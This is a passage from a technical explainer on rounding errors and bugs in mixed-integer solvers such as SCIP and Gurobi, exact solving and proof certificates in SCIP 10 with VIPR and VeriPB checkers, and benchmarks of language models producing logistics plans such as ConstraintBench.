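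In the van example, a price of €4.80 per unit of capacity proved that no load could cost less than €44.80. A general proof of this kind has a list of prices y for the constraints, r⁺ for the variables' lower limits and r⁻ for their upper limits. If no price is negative and Aᵀy + r⁺ − r⁻ = c holds exactly, then no plan can cost less than

bᵀy + ℓᵀr⁺ − uᵀr⁻

The solver's rounded prices, written here with hats, miss the equation by a residual:

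ε = c − Aᵀŷ − r̂⁺ + r̂⁻

Safe bounding keeps ŷ and adjusts the other prices in exact arithmetic, variable by variable:

rᵢ⁺ = r̂ᵢ⁺ + max(εᵢ, 0) and rᵢ⁻ = r̂ᵢ⁻ − min(εᵢ, 0)

The equation now holds, so the bound is valid, though usually a little weaker.

Suppose rounding had turned the van's price into €4.79 and left the other prices unchanged. The uncorrected bound would be 94 − 47.90 − 1.20 = €44.90, which is 10 cents higher than the relaxation's true minimum. The residuals for the four orders would be −6, −5, −5 and −4 cents. Each order's upper limit is 1, so the repair would subtract 20 cents, giving a safe bound of €44.70.

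For each negative residual, the repair subtracts its size times the variable's upper limit. If the variable has no upper limit, the bound falls to minus infinity and is useless. On the easier of two test sets, Hoen and Gleixner confirmed 93.8% of the leaves using only floating-point arithmetic. On the problems in that set with unlimited variables, the share was only 65.2%, and almost 30% of the leaves needed a complete exact solve. Modelers can make the solver's work much easier to check by putting a realistic upper limit on every quantity.

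### What the recheck found

The easier set has 57 problems that SCIP normally solves without trouble. The harder set has 50, which earlier researchers chose because their coefficients vary enormously in size or because small rounding errors grow quickly in them. Hoen and Gleixner ran each problem twice, the second time with its variables and constraints in a different order, and allowed three hours in total for solving and checking.

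The exact recheck found no wrong decision in either run on 55 of the 57 easy problems. On the hard set, it found none on 25 problems in the original order and 27 after reordering. These totals include runs that reached the time limit without a detected error, even on two problems where SCIP ran out of time before making any decision that could be checked. SCIP finished with a fully verified optimum on only 49 easy problems and 11 to 13 hard ones.

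Wrong decisions were very rare as a share of all leaves, at about 0.0002% on the easy set and 0.005% on the hard one. But the number of wrong leaves is a poor guide to the damage, as these runs in the original order show:

| Problem | SCIP's result | Exact result | Wrong leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPM2 | 13.75 | 13.75 | 39 of 688,018 |
| BERND2 | 11,209 | 113,091 | 4 of 31,081 |
| ALU10_7 | 83 | At least 1,243,230 | 1 of 811 |
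| AIM-200 | Infeasible | 200 | 1 of 7,414 |

VPM2, from the easy set, had 178 wrong leaves out of 649,085 after reordering. Nearly all were strong bound errors, and the answer was right both times. The only other easy problem with an error, DANO3_4, had one wrong leaf, and its objective value was off in the eighth decimal place.

The results for BERND2 and ALU10_7 are wrong in the same way as the warehouse result. SCIP accepted plans that break the constraints, so the reported costs are far too low. These costs are still valid lower bounds, but useless ones. Rounding each plan and checking it again would expose the error. For ALU10_7, the exact version of SCIP had found no feasible plan after more than five hours.

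On AIM-200, SCIP wrongly closed one leaf and reported that no solution existed. This error is worse for anyone relying on the solver's verdict, because there is no plan to check. If SCIP made the same error on a freight model, an agent might tell the dispatcher to drop an order that the fleet could have carried.

Rerunning a model in a different order can reveal a wrong answer. ALU10_1 has no solution, but SCIP returned a supposed solution with an objective value of 86 in the original order, then correctly reported "infeasible" after reordering. This test is easy to run, but passing it is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because SCIP gave the same wrong answers for ALU10_7 and AIM-200 in both orders.

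The hard problems were selected for being hard, so the failure of half of them can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary delivery models. The study also tested SCIP rather than Gurobi, and without most of the preprocessing and cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the relaxation) that solvers normally use. These shorten the search, so there are fewer leaves to get wrong, but they also involve additional arithmetic, and Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* lists both as possible sources of numerical trouble. SCIP is not the only solver that makes such errors. MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of test problems, labels 193 of them as numerically problematic, partly because different solvers had disagreed about the answers.

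### Tightening the tolerance

Hoen and Gleixner repeated the experiment allowing only smaller violations, with SCIP's feasibility tolerance cut from one millionth to one billionth. Solution errors fell considerably. On BERND2, AIM-200 and four other hard problems, SCIP now either found a plan that was exactly feasible, perhaps after a small correction, or ran out of time. The error on DANO3_4 disappeared.

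SCIP still returned slightly infeasible plans on ALU16_7 and NS1859355. The search trees also grew much larger, which took more time and created more leaves where an error could occur. On one problem, BLEND2, the result could no longer be verified after the change.

A very small tolerance can also cause the opposite mistake, because the solver may reject a valid plan if rounding errors are larger than the tolerance. AIMMS, a company that sells modeling software, warns in *GUROBI MIP Integrality* that Gurobi may then wrongly classify a problem as infeasible. Gurobi, the solver's maker, says that changing tolerances generally doesn't help with numerical problems and that rewriting the model works better.

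### Programming errors

A solver can also be wrong because of a bug in its code. SCIP grew from about 704,000 lines to over a million in ten years. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) presents a debugging program that takes a model on which a solver fails and keeps removing constraints, variables and coefficients as long as the failure persists. The reduced model is often small enough to trace by hand. Early versions of the tool contributed to 24 of the 51 documented fixes for mixed-integer bugs in SCIP versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1.

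One of these bugs had been on the developers' list for over three years. A preprocessing routine was supposed to use each variable's upper limit to calculate the largest value that part of a constraint could reach. Because of an indexing mistake, it used the first variable's limit for all of them and got 153,600 instead of 313,600.

Another bug made SCIP declare a solution of 23,706 optimal on a benchmark problem whose true optimum is 11,460. A cutting-plane routine treated a cost of about 11,646 as a proved lower bound, although it wasn't one, and rounded it up, which cut off the true optimum. The failure appeared only with some non-default settings. MIP-DD reduced the problem from 3,117 variables to 7 in less than an hour.

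Exact arithmetic alone would not have prevented either mistake, since a wrong formula gives a wrong answer in fractions too. It also takes longer, about eight times as long in a comparison cited in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025).

Sometimes the code and the rounding together cause the error. In one reduced model, SCIP had to enforce 20,000,007x ≥ 1.198, where x is 0 or 1, so x must be 1. SCIP divided both sides by 20,000,007, which left x ≥ 0.00000006. Because this bound was smaller than its tolerance, SCIP deleted the constraint as redundant and allowed x = 0. A constraint linking a warehouse's shipments to whether it is open has the same form. If 1.198 units have to leave the warehouse, it has to be open, but a huge constant can cause the solver to drop that requirement.

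One of MIP-DD's checks would also be useful to a dispatcher. The tool starts from a plan known to be feasible. If the solver's lower bound is higher than the cost of that plan, the solver has made an error, whatever the cause. An agent's draft can serve as that plan. If the draft passes an exact check against the model and costs less than the solver's claimed minimum by more than the gap, the solver is wrong.

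### Which logistics models are at risk

Loading and staffing models are fairly safe when all their variables, coefficients and limits are whole numbers of moderate size. Rounding moves each variable by at most 0.00001. The weights in the van example add up to 20, so a load that Gurobi accepts within its tolerances could exceed the limit by at most 0.000201 after rounding. But the rounded load weighs a whole number of units, so it can't exceed the limit. The same argument works for any such constraint whose coefficients add up to less than about 100,000. The bound can still be wrong, though, if the solver discarded a leaf it should have kept.

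The risk is greater in models that combine yes-or-no decisions with large constants, such as models that open depots or hire vehicles at a fixed cost, and routing models with delivery times. A routing model typically requires a van that drives from customer A to customer B to reach B after leaving A, and uses a large constant to switch this rule off for journeys the van doesn't make. If an agent records times as seconds since 1970, as many computer systems do, it may choose a constant of 2 billion. A journey variable of 0.99999 then counts as 1 but relaxes the rule by 20,000 seconds, so the plan could have the van arrive at B more than five hours before it could get there. Counting seconds from the start of a ten-hour shift reduces the constant to 36,000 and the error to about a third of a second.

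Large penalties in the objective cause a different problem. Suppose a model charges €1 million for each undelivered order, five orders can't be delivered, and driving costs €2,000. The total is about €5 million, so with the default gap of 0.01%, the solver can report a plan as optimal when it costs up to €500 more than necessary, a quarter of the driving cost. Gurobi recommends treating the goals as separate objectives, in order of priority.

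Gurobi recommends that constraint coefficients span no more than six orders of magnitude, preferably between 0.001 and 1,000,000, and that limits be around a million or less. The solver prints the actual ranges at the start of each run and warns when they are too wide. A tool server that returns only the status, cost and plan would not pass on that warning.

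## SCIP 10 and proofs that a second program can check

Since version 10, released in November 2025, SCIP has had a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs exactly, which removes the rounding errors described in the previous section. The mode uses no tolerances, so a plan that violates a constraint by a billionth doesn't count as feasible. SCIP can also write out a proof of its result for a much simpler program to check. The proof guards against programming errors too, because a wrong formula in SCIP's code would usually produce a step that the checker rejects.

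### Exact answers from mostly inexact arithmetic

Users have to switch on the exact mode before they load a model, because rounding can begin as soon as the solver reads the file. Floating-point arithmetic can't represent 4.8 exactly, for example, but the exact mode stores it as 24/5.

Calculating everything in fractions would take far too long. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, the exact mode therefore does much of its work in floating-point arithmetic, but sets the processor to round each result up or down, whichever keeps the result valid. Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, explain how this works for a constraint. Suppose a computer keeps only three decimals, and a constraint limits a total that includes ⅓x, where x lies between 0 and 4. Rounding ⅓ down to 0.333 loosens the constraint, so it still allows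 every feasible plan. Rounding up to 0.334 would tighten it, so the solver compensates by raising the limit by 0.004, the rounding step of 0.001 times the largest possible x.

SCIP computes lower bounds with methods such as the repair of rounded prices described in the previous section. If a repair fails, for instance because a variable has no upper limit, SCIP solves the linear program again in exact fractions. It also does this in a few situations where an exact solution speeds up the overall search, such as when a subproblem's bound is very close to the value at which SCIP could discard the subproblem.

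Candidate plans also need repair, because the fast methods that find them still use tolerances. SCIP rounds the whole-number variables, fixes them at those values, and solves exactly for the rest. The €2 plan with the closed warehouse would fail this test.

Many of the techniques that make ordinary solvers fast are hard to use in exact solving. The exact mode has only one family of cutting planes, which Eifler and Gleixner added. It let exact SCIP solve 21.5% more problems and reduced solving times by 26.8%. A floating-point coefficient written as an exact fraction can have a denominator in the quadrillions, and such fractions sometimes slowed the exact linear solver badly. Eifler and Gleixner therefore replace each coefficient with a nearby fraction that has a smaller denominator, and adjust the limit to keep the constraint valid.

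*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) added two ways to discard subproblems without solving a linear program. Constraint propagation derives tighter limits on variables. In the van example, once order 1 is loaded, only 4 units of capacity remain, so orders 2 and 3 cannot be loaded. Dual proof analysis turns the argument that eliminated one subproblem into a new constraint, which may eliminate others. Together they reduced the running time by 23.4%.

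### What exactness costs

The SCIP 10 report compares three versions of the solver on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems, with three random seeds per problem and a two-hour limit per run. At least one version finished 350 of these runs, and all three finished 153.

| Version | Runs solved | Mean time, 350 runs | Mean time, 153 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mode | 161 | 2,731 s | 798 s |
| Floating point, same features | 235 | 1,059 s | 223 s |
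| Floating point, default settings | 342 | 255 s | 118 s |

On the 350 runs, the exact mode was almost 11 times slower than the default. Exact arithmetic accounts for a factor of 2.6, and the missing techniques for a factor of about 4. The real slowdown is larger, because 189 of the exact runs were cut off at the two-hour limit. On the 153 runs that every version finished, the exact mode was 6.8 times slower than the default and 3.6 times slower than the version with the same features.

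Slower arithmetic explains only part of the slowdown. On those 153 runs, the exact mode explored about two and a half times as many subproblems as the floating-point version with the same features. Exactly feasible plans are harder to find, and the exact mode has to close the optimality gap completely.

According to the report, the slowdown varies enormously between problems. Exact mode will probably still be practical for a loading model that normally takes a few seconds, but probably not for a routing model that normally runs overnight.

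### Three rules

SCIP writes its proofs in a format called VIPR, which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, designed to be as simple as possible. A VIPR certificate begins with the problem itself, in exact numbers. Then come the best solution found, the claimed bounds, and a list of derived constraints, each with a reason. The checker goes through the list from top to bottom and needs only three rules of inference:

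- **Adding inequalities.** The solver may multiply constraints by suitable numbers and add them up. The Farkas certificate for the depot was a proof of this kind.
- **Rounding.** If a constraint contains only whole-number variables with whole-number coefficients, its left side is always a whole number. An upper limit of 0.8 can therefore drop to 0.
- **Combining two cases.** If a constraint holds when x ≤ 0 and also when x ≥ 1, it holds for every whole number x.

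These rules turn a branch-and-bound tree into a plain list. Each branch starts with an assumption, and the rule for two cases removes the assumptions on the way back up to the root.

### A certificate for the van

In the van example, let S be the total saving, 30x₁ + 24x₂ + 24x₃ + 16x₄, so that the cost is 94 − S. The problem section contains this objective, the capacity constraint 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 4x₄ ≤ 10, and the limits of 0 and 1 on each variable. The solution section contains the plan that loads orders 2 and 3 and saves €48. These seven lines prove that no plan saves more:

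| Line | Constraint | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≤ 0 | Assumption | Line 1 |
| 2 | S ≤ 48 | 4.8 × capacity + 1.2 × line 1 − 3.2 × (x₄ ≥ 0) | Line 1 |
| 3 | x₁ ≥ 1 | Assumption | Line 3 |
| 4 | x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.8 | ⅕ × capacity − 1.2 × line 3 − 0.8 × (x₄ ≥ 0) | Line 3 |
| 5 | x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0 | Line 4, rounded down | Line 3 |
| 6 | S ≤ 46 | 24 × line 5 + 30 × (x₁ ≤ 1) + 16 × (x₄ ≤ 1) | Line 3 |
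| 7 | S ≤ 48 | Lines 2 and 6, combined | Nothing |

Lines 1 and 2 cover the case in which order 1 stays behind. The capacity constraint, multiplied by the price of €4.80 per unit, limits the savings to €48. Lines 3 to 6 cover the case in which order 1 travels. The remaining 4 units of capacity give 5(x₂ + x₃) ≤ 4, so x₂ + x₃ is at most 0.8, which rounds down to 0. That leaves savings of at most €30 from order 1 and €16 from order 4, or €46 in total. The savings are therefore at most €48 in both cases, as line 7 states, and the cost is at least 94 − 48 = €46.

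The checker multiplies, adds, compares the result with the constraint on that line, and tracks the assumptions. If the solver had omitted the case in which order 1 travels, the list would end at line 2, and the checker would reject the claim because line 2 still depends on an assumption.

A checker also accepts a much shorter proof, which takes three lines and no cases. All the savings are even, so half of S is a whole number. The capacity constraint and the limits on the variables imply that half of S is at most 24.6, which rounds down to 24, so S is at most 48.

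Certificates can also cover runs that stop early. A one-line proof of S ≤ 49.2 gives a valid lower bound of €44.80 on the cost. Cheung and colleagues used their checker to verify the bounds in certificates from runs that had reached a time or file-size limit. A planner who stops a run with a 3% gap can therefore have a proof of that gap.

### Filling in the rounded steps

A solver that works mainly in floating-point arithmetic will often use a multiplier slightly different from 4.8, such as 4.81 in line 2. The capacity constraint then gives 24.05x₂ where S has 24x₂, so the line is not an exact sum and a strict checker would reject it. Because x₂ can't be negative, adding −0.05 × (x₂ ≥ 0) corrects the coefficient. Similar corrections for the other variables give S ≤ 48.1, and since S is a whole number, the rounding rule still gives S ≤ 48.

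Eifler and Gleixner wrote a separate program that makes these corrections after the run. SCIP writes the incomplete step, together with the variable limits it relied on, and the program fills in the missing terms in exact arithmetic. A mistake in this program can't cause the checker to accept a false bound, because the checker still tests every completed line.

### Large files, quick checks

Cheung and colleagues tested the format on the 57 easy and 50 hard problems from the previous section, using an early exact version of SCIP. Within one hour and 10 gigabytes of output, it solved and wrote certificates for 39 of the easy problems and 14 of the hard ones. On the 39 easy problems, solving and writing the certificate took 48 seconds on average, and checking it took less than 12.

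Many certificates contained far more than the proof needed, so the researchers wrote a program that removes unused lines. It shrank one certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes. In that problem, the first relaxation had given the final bound, and the solver used the rest of the search only to find a plan that matched it.

The way a problem is modeled can also affect the size of the certificate and the time needed to check it. Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj (2018), in *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements*, used exact SCIP to settle cases of an open question about families of sets. Their first model had 255 variables and produced a 21-gigabyte certificate that took 21 minutes to check. After they added known mathematical results to the model, the certificate shrank to 163 megabytes and the check took 29 seconds. A delivery model could similarly include facts that the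 solver would otherwise have to discover, such as the smallest number of vans that can carry the total weight.

### The step without a proof

Before branching, SCIP simplifies the model in a step called presolving. In exact mode it uses exact fractions for this step, but VIPR currently cannot certify it. The main certificate therefore covers only the simplified problem. SCIP writes additional proof data so a checker can confirm that the final plan is feasible in the original model.

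An error in presolving could get past both checks. Suppose a bug removed order 2 from the van model. The best remaining load would be orders 1 and 4, which cost €48, while the true optimum is €46. The certificate would correctly prove that the simplified model has no cheaper plan, and the plan would fit the original van. The indexing mistake that stayed on SCIP's bug list for over three years was in a presolving routine.

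A separate kind of proof can certify presolving, but only for models in which every variable is a yes-or-no decision and all the data are whole numbers. The van model meets these conditions, but a model with continuous variables for arrival times or tonnages does not. Users of such a model can switch presolving off and accept a longer run.

### Who checks the checker?

The standard VIPR checker, viprchk, is a C++ program that works in exact arithmetic. It is far smaller than SCIP but can still contain mistakes. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a forged certificate that viprchk wrongly accepted. The problem was to maximize x₁ + x₂, where each variable can be 0 or 1, so the optimum is 2. The certificate listed a solution with the value 1 and then cited it as the reason for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. A solution with the value 1 shows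 only that the optimum is at least 1. The equivalent forgery for the van would list the agent's plan, which saves €46, and cite it as proof that no plan saves more.

They could also make viprchk reject a correct proof by changing just one line number in the certificate. These numbers mark where each constraint is no longer needed, and viprchk relies on them to delete constraints and save memory.

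Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to write such certificates, but their judgment doesn't cover a file that a language-model agent has written or edited. Their own checker, which caught the forgeries, turns each certificate into a long logical formula that is true exactly when the certificate is valid. They proved this equivalence with Why3, a program-verification tool, but the proof doesn't cover the roughly 4,500 lines of C++ that build the formula. Their checker was also slower, averaging 104 seconds on the easy problems, compared with 42 for viprchk.

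The SCIP 10 report describes another VIPR checker as more rigorous than viprchk. Its developers used CakeML, a programming language with a formally verified compiler, and verified the checker in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs down to basic logical steps. This checker is the better choice when a lot of money or people's safety depends on the plan.

### Models with only yes-or-no decisions

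Many logistics questions contain only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an order goes on a particular van or whether a nurse works a particular night. If the coefficients are also whole numbers, researchers call the constraints pseudo-Boolean. Solvers for these problems can write proofs in the VeriPB format, which also uses addition and rounding.

VeriPB has another rule that helps when vehicles or orders are interchangeable. Orders 2 and 3 in the van example have the same weight and the same courier price, so a solver can save time by requiring that the van carry order 3 only if it also carries order 2. This excludes the feasible plan that loads order 3 alone, but an equally good plan always remains. VIPR's three rules can't justify this shortcut because they derive only constraints that every feasible plan satisfies. In VeriPB, the solver can justify it by naming the swap that turns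 each excluded plan into an allowed one.

*PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) includes an example that can be read as a van-loading problem. Twelve items have sizes 10, 9, 8, 8, 6, 5 and six times 4, which add up to 70. Five vans hold 14 units each, also 70 in total, yet the items don't fit. Dividing each van's capacity constraint by 4 and rounding down shows why. Each van then has three slots, an item of size 8 or more takes two, and a smaller item takes one. The four large items and eight small ones need 16 slots, but the vans have only 15.

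This argument takes 11 lines in VIPR's rules, with a division and a rounding for each van and a final sum that gives the contradiction. The VeriPB proof in Szeider's test had 687 lines, and checking it took less than a second.

Two formally verified checkers can read VeriPB proofs. CakePB, built with HOL4 and CakeML, is a standalone program that returns a verdict. Szeider's PBLean works inside the Lean proof assistant and turns the result into a theorem that other Lean proofs can use. PBLean is much slower. On a graph problem with a proof of about 63,000 lines, it took about 200 seconds, while CakePB took less than one.

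Verification can also cover the step from the original problem to the constraints. CakePB includes verified translations for graph problems, and PBLean includes them for several kinds of problem. For the loading problem, Szeider proved in Lean that if the pseudo-Boolean constraints have no solution, then no packing exists. The theorem is about items and bins instead of inequalities, so a missing constraint or a swapped index in the translation would have made the proof fail, but the proof does not check that the sizes were entered correctly.

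### Commercial solvers

Gurobi cannot prove its solutions truly optimal, according to its guidance quoted in the previous section. According to the SCIP 10 report, floating-point solvers in general cannot, by design, produce certificates that others can verify. Users can't easily rebuild the proof either, because most solvers don't make their search trees and cutting planes readily available, as Cheung and colleagues noted in 2017.

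A company can still use a commercial solver to find the plan and exact SCIP to prove the bound. The proof doesn't have to establish the exact optimum. If Gurobi finds a plan for €10,000, the user can add the constraint that the cost is at most €9,900 and use SCIP to prove that the model now has no solution. SCIP can then discard subproblems earlier than if it had to find and prove the optimum. The resulting certificate shows that no plan in the model is cheaper by 1% or more.

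### The problem section

Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj point out that a VIPR check proves the result only for the program written in the certificate's problem section. If a programming error had put different constraints there, they would have had a valid proof of a different theorem. They therefore wrote a second checker in the proof assistant Coq. It independently builds the constraints from the mathematical definition and compares them with the problem section, which took less than five seconds.

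This worked because a short definition determined every constraint in their problem. A company could write a similar program to rebuild a loading model from its order table. The program would catch an agent that dropped an order or mistyped a weight, but not an error in the table itself. If the table gives the van's capacity as 9 instead of 10, the rebuilt model matches the problem section, and every checker accepts the proof that no plan costs less than €54.

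## ConstraintBench: plans written by language models and scored against Gurobi

Checking a certificate can't reveal a wrong capacity in its own problem section, so it matters who writes the constraints. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models 200 planning tasks in plain English, asked only for a plan, and tested each plan with a separate program that contained the constraints.

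### Design

ConstraintBench has 20 tasks for each of ten kinds of problem, including vehicle routing, shift scheduling and the choice of warehouse sites. A language-model agent wrote the scenarios from random combinations of industry, region and company size, and Gurobi solved a formal model of each. When a draft had no feasible plan, the agent received the conflicting constraints and tried again. Tso and colleagues kept only tasks that Gurobi solved to proven optimality, so every task has a feasible plan and a known optimal objective value.

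Each model had one attempt per task, with no solver and no feedback. It could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for its reasoning and its answer. The checking program then took four steps:

1. It read the answer into decision variables and rejected unknown names, negative quantities and missing fields.
2. It tested every constraint, including special requirements in the prompt, such as a warehouse that has to stay open.
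3. It calculated the cost from the decisions and ignored the cost that the model had reported.
4. It compared the result with Gurobi's optimum.

A plan that broke even one constraint counted as infeasible. A feasible plan counted as optimal if its cost was within 0.1% of Gurobi's. Only the fourth step needs a solver.

### Results

| Model | Feasible | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
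| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% |

The score for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 13 tasks without a readable answer, probably because the model used up its allowance on reasoning.

Feasible plans reached 89% to 96% of the optimal value on average, depending on the model. Tso and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is satisfying the constraints, and that finding a good plan is easier once a model has found a feasible one. However, the average excludes plans that failed. Of all attempts, 38.1% produced a feasible plan within 5% of the optimum.

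The results also depend heavily on the kind of problem:

| Kind of task | Feasible | Feasible and within 0.1% | Median gap of feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0% | 9.41% |
| Order fulfillment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0% | 7.04% (one plan) |

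In vehicle routing, the three OpenAI models produced feasible routes for 65% to 80% of the tasks, and the other three models did so for 10% each. Of the 50 feasible routing plans, three came within 1% of the shortest total distance. Smaller differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another, because there were only 20 tasks of each kind and each model attempted each task once.

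### What the checker caught

The checker recorded 4,314 violations in 1,200 attempts. Almost two thirds came from project planning and crew assignment. In project planning, all six models gave tasks too few periods in nearly every scenario. Since models from three companies made this same mistake, asking a second language model to review the plan is unlikely to help.

Tso and colleagues believe that the models misunderstood how durations work in these tasks. A difference in counting could also produce this pattern, although that is speculation. If a three-day job starts on day 1, many people would write that it finishes on day 3. A checker that subtracts the start from the finish would count two days and reject the plan, so the planner needs to be given the checker's conventions.

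Bin packing accounted for another 691 violations, most of them references to bins that didn't exist, such as "b2-1". The models seem to have treated b2 as a type of bin with several copies. Checking each name against the list of bins is enough to catch this error.

The 615 violations in vehicle routing, shift scheduling and investment planning are harder to spot. The models typically built a sensible route that missed a delivery window, or a roster that skipped a rest period. A dispatcher who glanced at such a route would probably approve it, because finding the error requires adding up the driving times stop by stop. The 105 violations in facility location and order fulfillment are similarly hard to spot. Many of those plans exceeded a budget or missed a minimum order, often by a small amount.

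### Wrong costs for the models' own plans

The models also had to report the cost or profit of their plans. In 150 of the 1,200 attempts, the reported figure didn't match the decisions in the plan. Each model made this mistake on 20 to 34 tasks, and the median error ranged from 3.8% for o4-mini to 20.9% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value. Gemini reported an investment return of 0.1057 as 105.7.

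These errors matter most when an agent writes several drafts and keeps the one with the lowest reported cost. In the van example, an agent that reported its €48 plan as costing €42 would keep it and discard the €46 plan. The solver's bound would expose this mistake, because no load can cost less than €46, but it would miss a €48 plan reported at €47. Recalculating the cost from the plan's decisions catches both errors.

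### Why did no plan reach the optimum in facility location?

In a facility location task, a company decides which sites to open and which site serves each customer. The six models produced 102 feasible plans, and even the best cost 0.80% more than Gurobi's. Tso and colleagues attribute this to the models' heuristic of opening cheap sites and assigning nearby customers to them, which they say gives decent plans but misses the exact trade-off between fixed costs, running costs and capacity.

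Another reason may be that Gurobi solved a relaxation of the task that the language models received. In the formulation printed in the paper, xᵢⱼ is the share of customer i's demand that site j serves, and it can be any fraction between 0 and 1. But the sample prompt, about a network of car dealerships, requires each dealership to be "served by exactly one open center". The description of the checker also gives one facility per customer as an example of a constraint. If Gurobi solved the printed formulation, its optimum would still be a valid lower bound, but possibly one that no allowed plan can reach.

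Suppose three dealerships need 60 units each, and each center can supply 90 units and costs €1,000 to open. If centers can share a dealership, two centers can supply all 180 units for €2,000. If each dealership must be supplied by a single center, each center can supply only one dealership, so the company has to open three centers for €3,000. A model that found this plan, the best possible under the single-center rule, would get a gap of 50% relative to the €2,000 plan.

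This is an inference from the printed text of ConstraintBench, and the actual code may use whole-number assignments. It is plausible because none of the site-selection plans was optimal. GPT-5.2-pro found the optimum in 90% of the production planning tasks and 70% of the job-shop tasks, so even rough rules should find the best combination of sites at least occasionally.

However, splitting can't easily explain a median gap of 9.41%. In the printed formulation, the cost of serving a customer depends on the site's rate, not the distance, so splitting helps only when a site is full. The sample prompt lists a center with a capacity of 500 units and dealerships that need 60 or 70. Opening this center costs $42,000, and supplying 70 units from it costs another $252. Moving part of a dealership's demand would therefore barely change the total unless it meant one fewer center had to open. The models'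 plans were most likely too expensive, though the reference may have made some look worse than they were.

Solving the 20 tasks again with every xᵢⱼ restricted to 0 or 1 would settle the question. The feasibility scores would stay the same.

Tso and colleagues say that using Gurobi for the reference solutions eliminates the data-quality problems of earlier benchmarks. This is true only if each prompt describes the same problem as its formal model.

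### Newer models

The models in ConstraintBench date from early 2026 or before. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models, again without tools, on 1,132 scheduling problems from established collections. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, did best, producing feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems, compared with an average of 15.2%. It solved at least 96% of the job-shop problems at every difficulty level, but only 4% of the hardest problems in one class of project scheduling.

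Its feasible schedules also varied widely in quality. On plainly worded problems, the median gap was 4.3% but the mean was 747.1%, because a few schedules were extremely long. A planner therefore still has to check each schedule, even though the typical one is good.

Sharma and Sharma also described the same problems in different ways. On 470 of them, GPT-5.5's share of feasible schedules fell from 84.0% to 61.5% when the order of the constraints, the setting and the wording all varied. For five other models, changing only the order of the constraints altered the rate of violations by more than chance would explain. An agent could therefore produce a valid roster but fail when given the same rules in a different order.

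Access to a solver doesn't always help. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) tested 13 models on 300 scheduling problems. Solver assistance improved feasibility for ten models and reduced it for three, with changes ranging from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 52.

Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, got much stronger results from gpt-5.6-sol, which OpenAI released in July. The problems were to decide how much stock to order, which queue a server should work on next, and which products to offer. In all ten problem classes, the model's average result was better than or within 0.1% of the best method's in the papers the problems came from. In several classes, that method was exact.

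The conditions were very different from those in ConstraintBench. The model had no Gurobi, but it could run Python for up to an hour on most problems, so it could simulate a policy and improve it before answering. Feasible answers were also much easier to find, because a stock order can be any whole number up to the maximum, whereas a delivery route has to respect every time window and load limit. Baek didn't test routing and gave no proof of how the algorithms perform on other problems.

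Baek also repeated some of the tests without Python. For individual stock problems, the model now mostly used simple formulas, and five of its six policies cost 3.5% to 13% more than the best established policy. But when Baek asked for a general program that could handle any such problem, the model wrote one without testing it, and this program, which could do its searching when it ran, beat the established policies on all six problems.

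This suggests asking a language model for a program that searches for plans instead of the plan itself. The program's output must still be checked. In *FrontierOR*, models wrote programs from written descriptions of large problems. Most of the programs ran, but they often failed to produce feasible plans as the problems grew.

### Training a model to write routes

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write solutions directly. For each kind of problem, they trained it on 500,000 examples solved by specialized programs. One kind of problem was vehicle routing with load limits but no delivery windows. After this training, only 59% of the model's routing plans were feasible. Most violations were slight, such as a vehicle carrying a little more than its limit, which tends to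 shorten the total distance.

A second round of training rewarded the model for meeting each constraint, and the share of feasible plans rose to 80%. Jiang and colleagues then had the model write eight plans per problem and kept the shortest feasible one. This gave a feasible plan every time, with an average gap of 4.53%. Choosing among the eight plans requires a checker to identify the infeasible ones. On the largest problems, with 70 to 100 locations, a single plan was feasible only 72% of the time.

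*VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on both text and images of the problems finds better solutions than a text-only model and handles larger problems better.

### Large routing problems under a time limit

Jiang and colleagues compared their trained model with three systems in which a language model writes a formal model and a conventional solver solves it. These systems had about as much time as the trained model needed, roughly 11 seconds per routing problem.

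| System | Solver | 10–30 locations: feasible, gap | 70–100 locations: feasible, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMOPT | CPLEX | 100%, 2.59% | 5%, 68.98% |
| DRoC | Gurobi | 100%, 7.96% | 9%, 96.51% |
| ORLM | COPT | 100%, 13.83% | 90%, 192.00% |
| Trained model | None | 100%, 1.70% | 100%, 7.24% |

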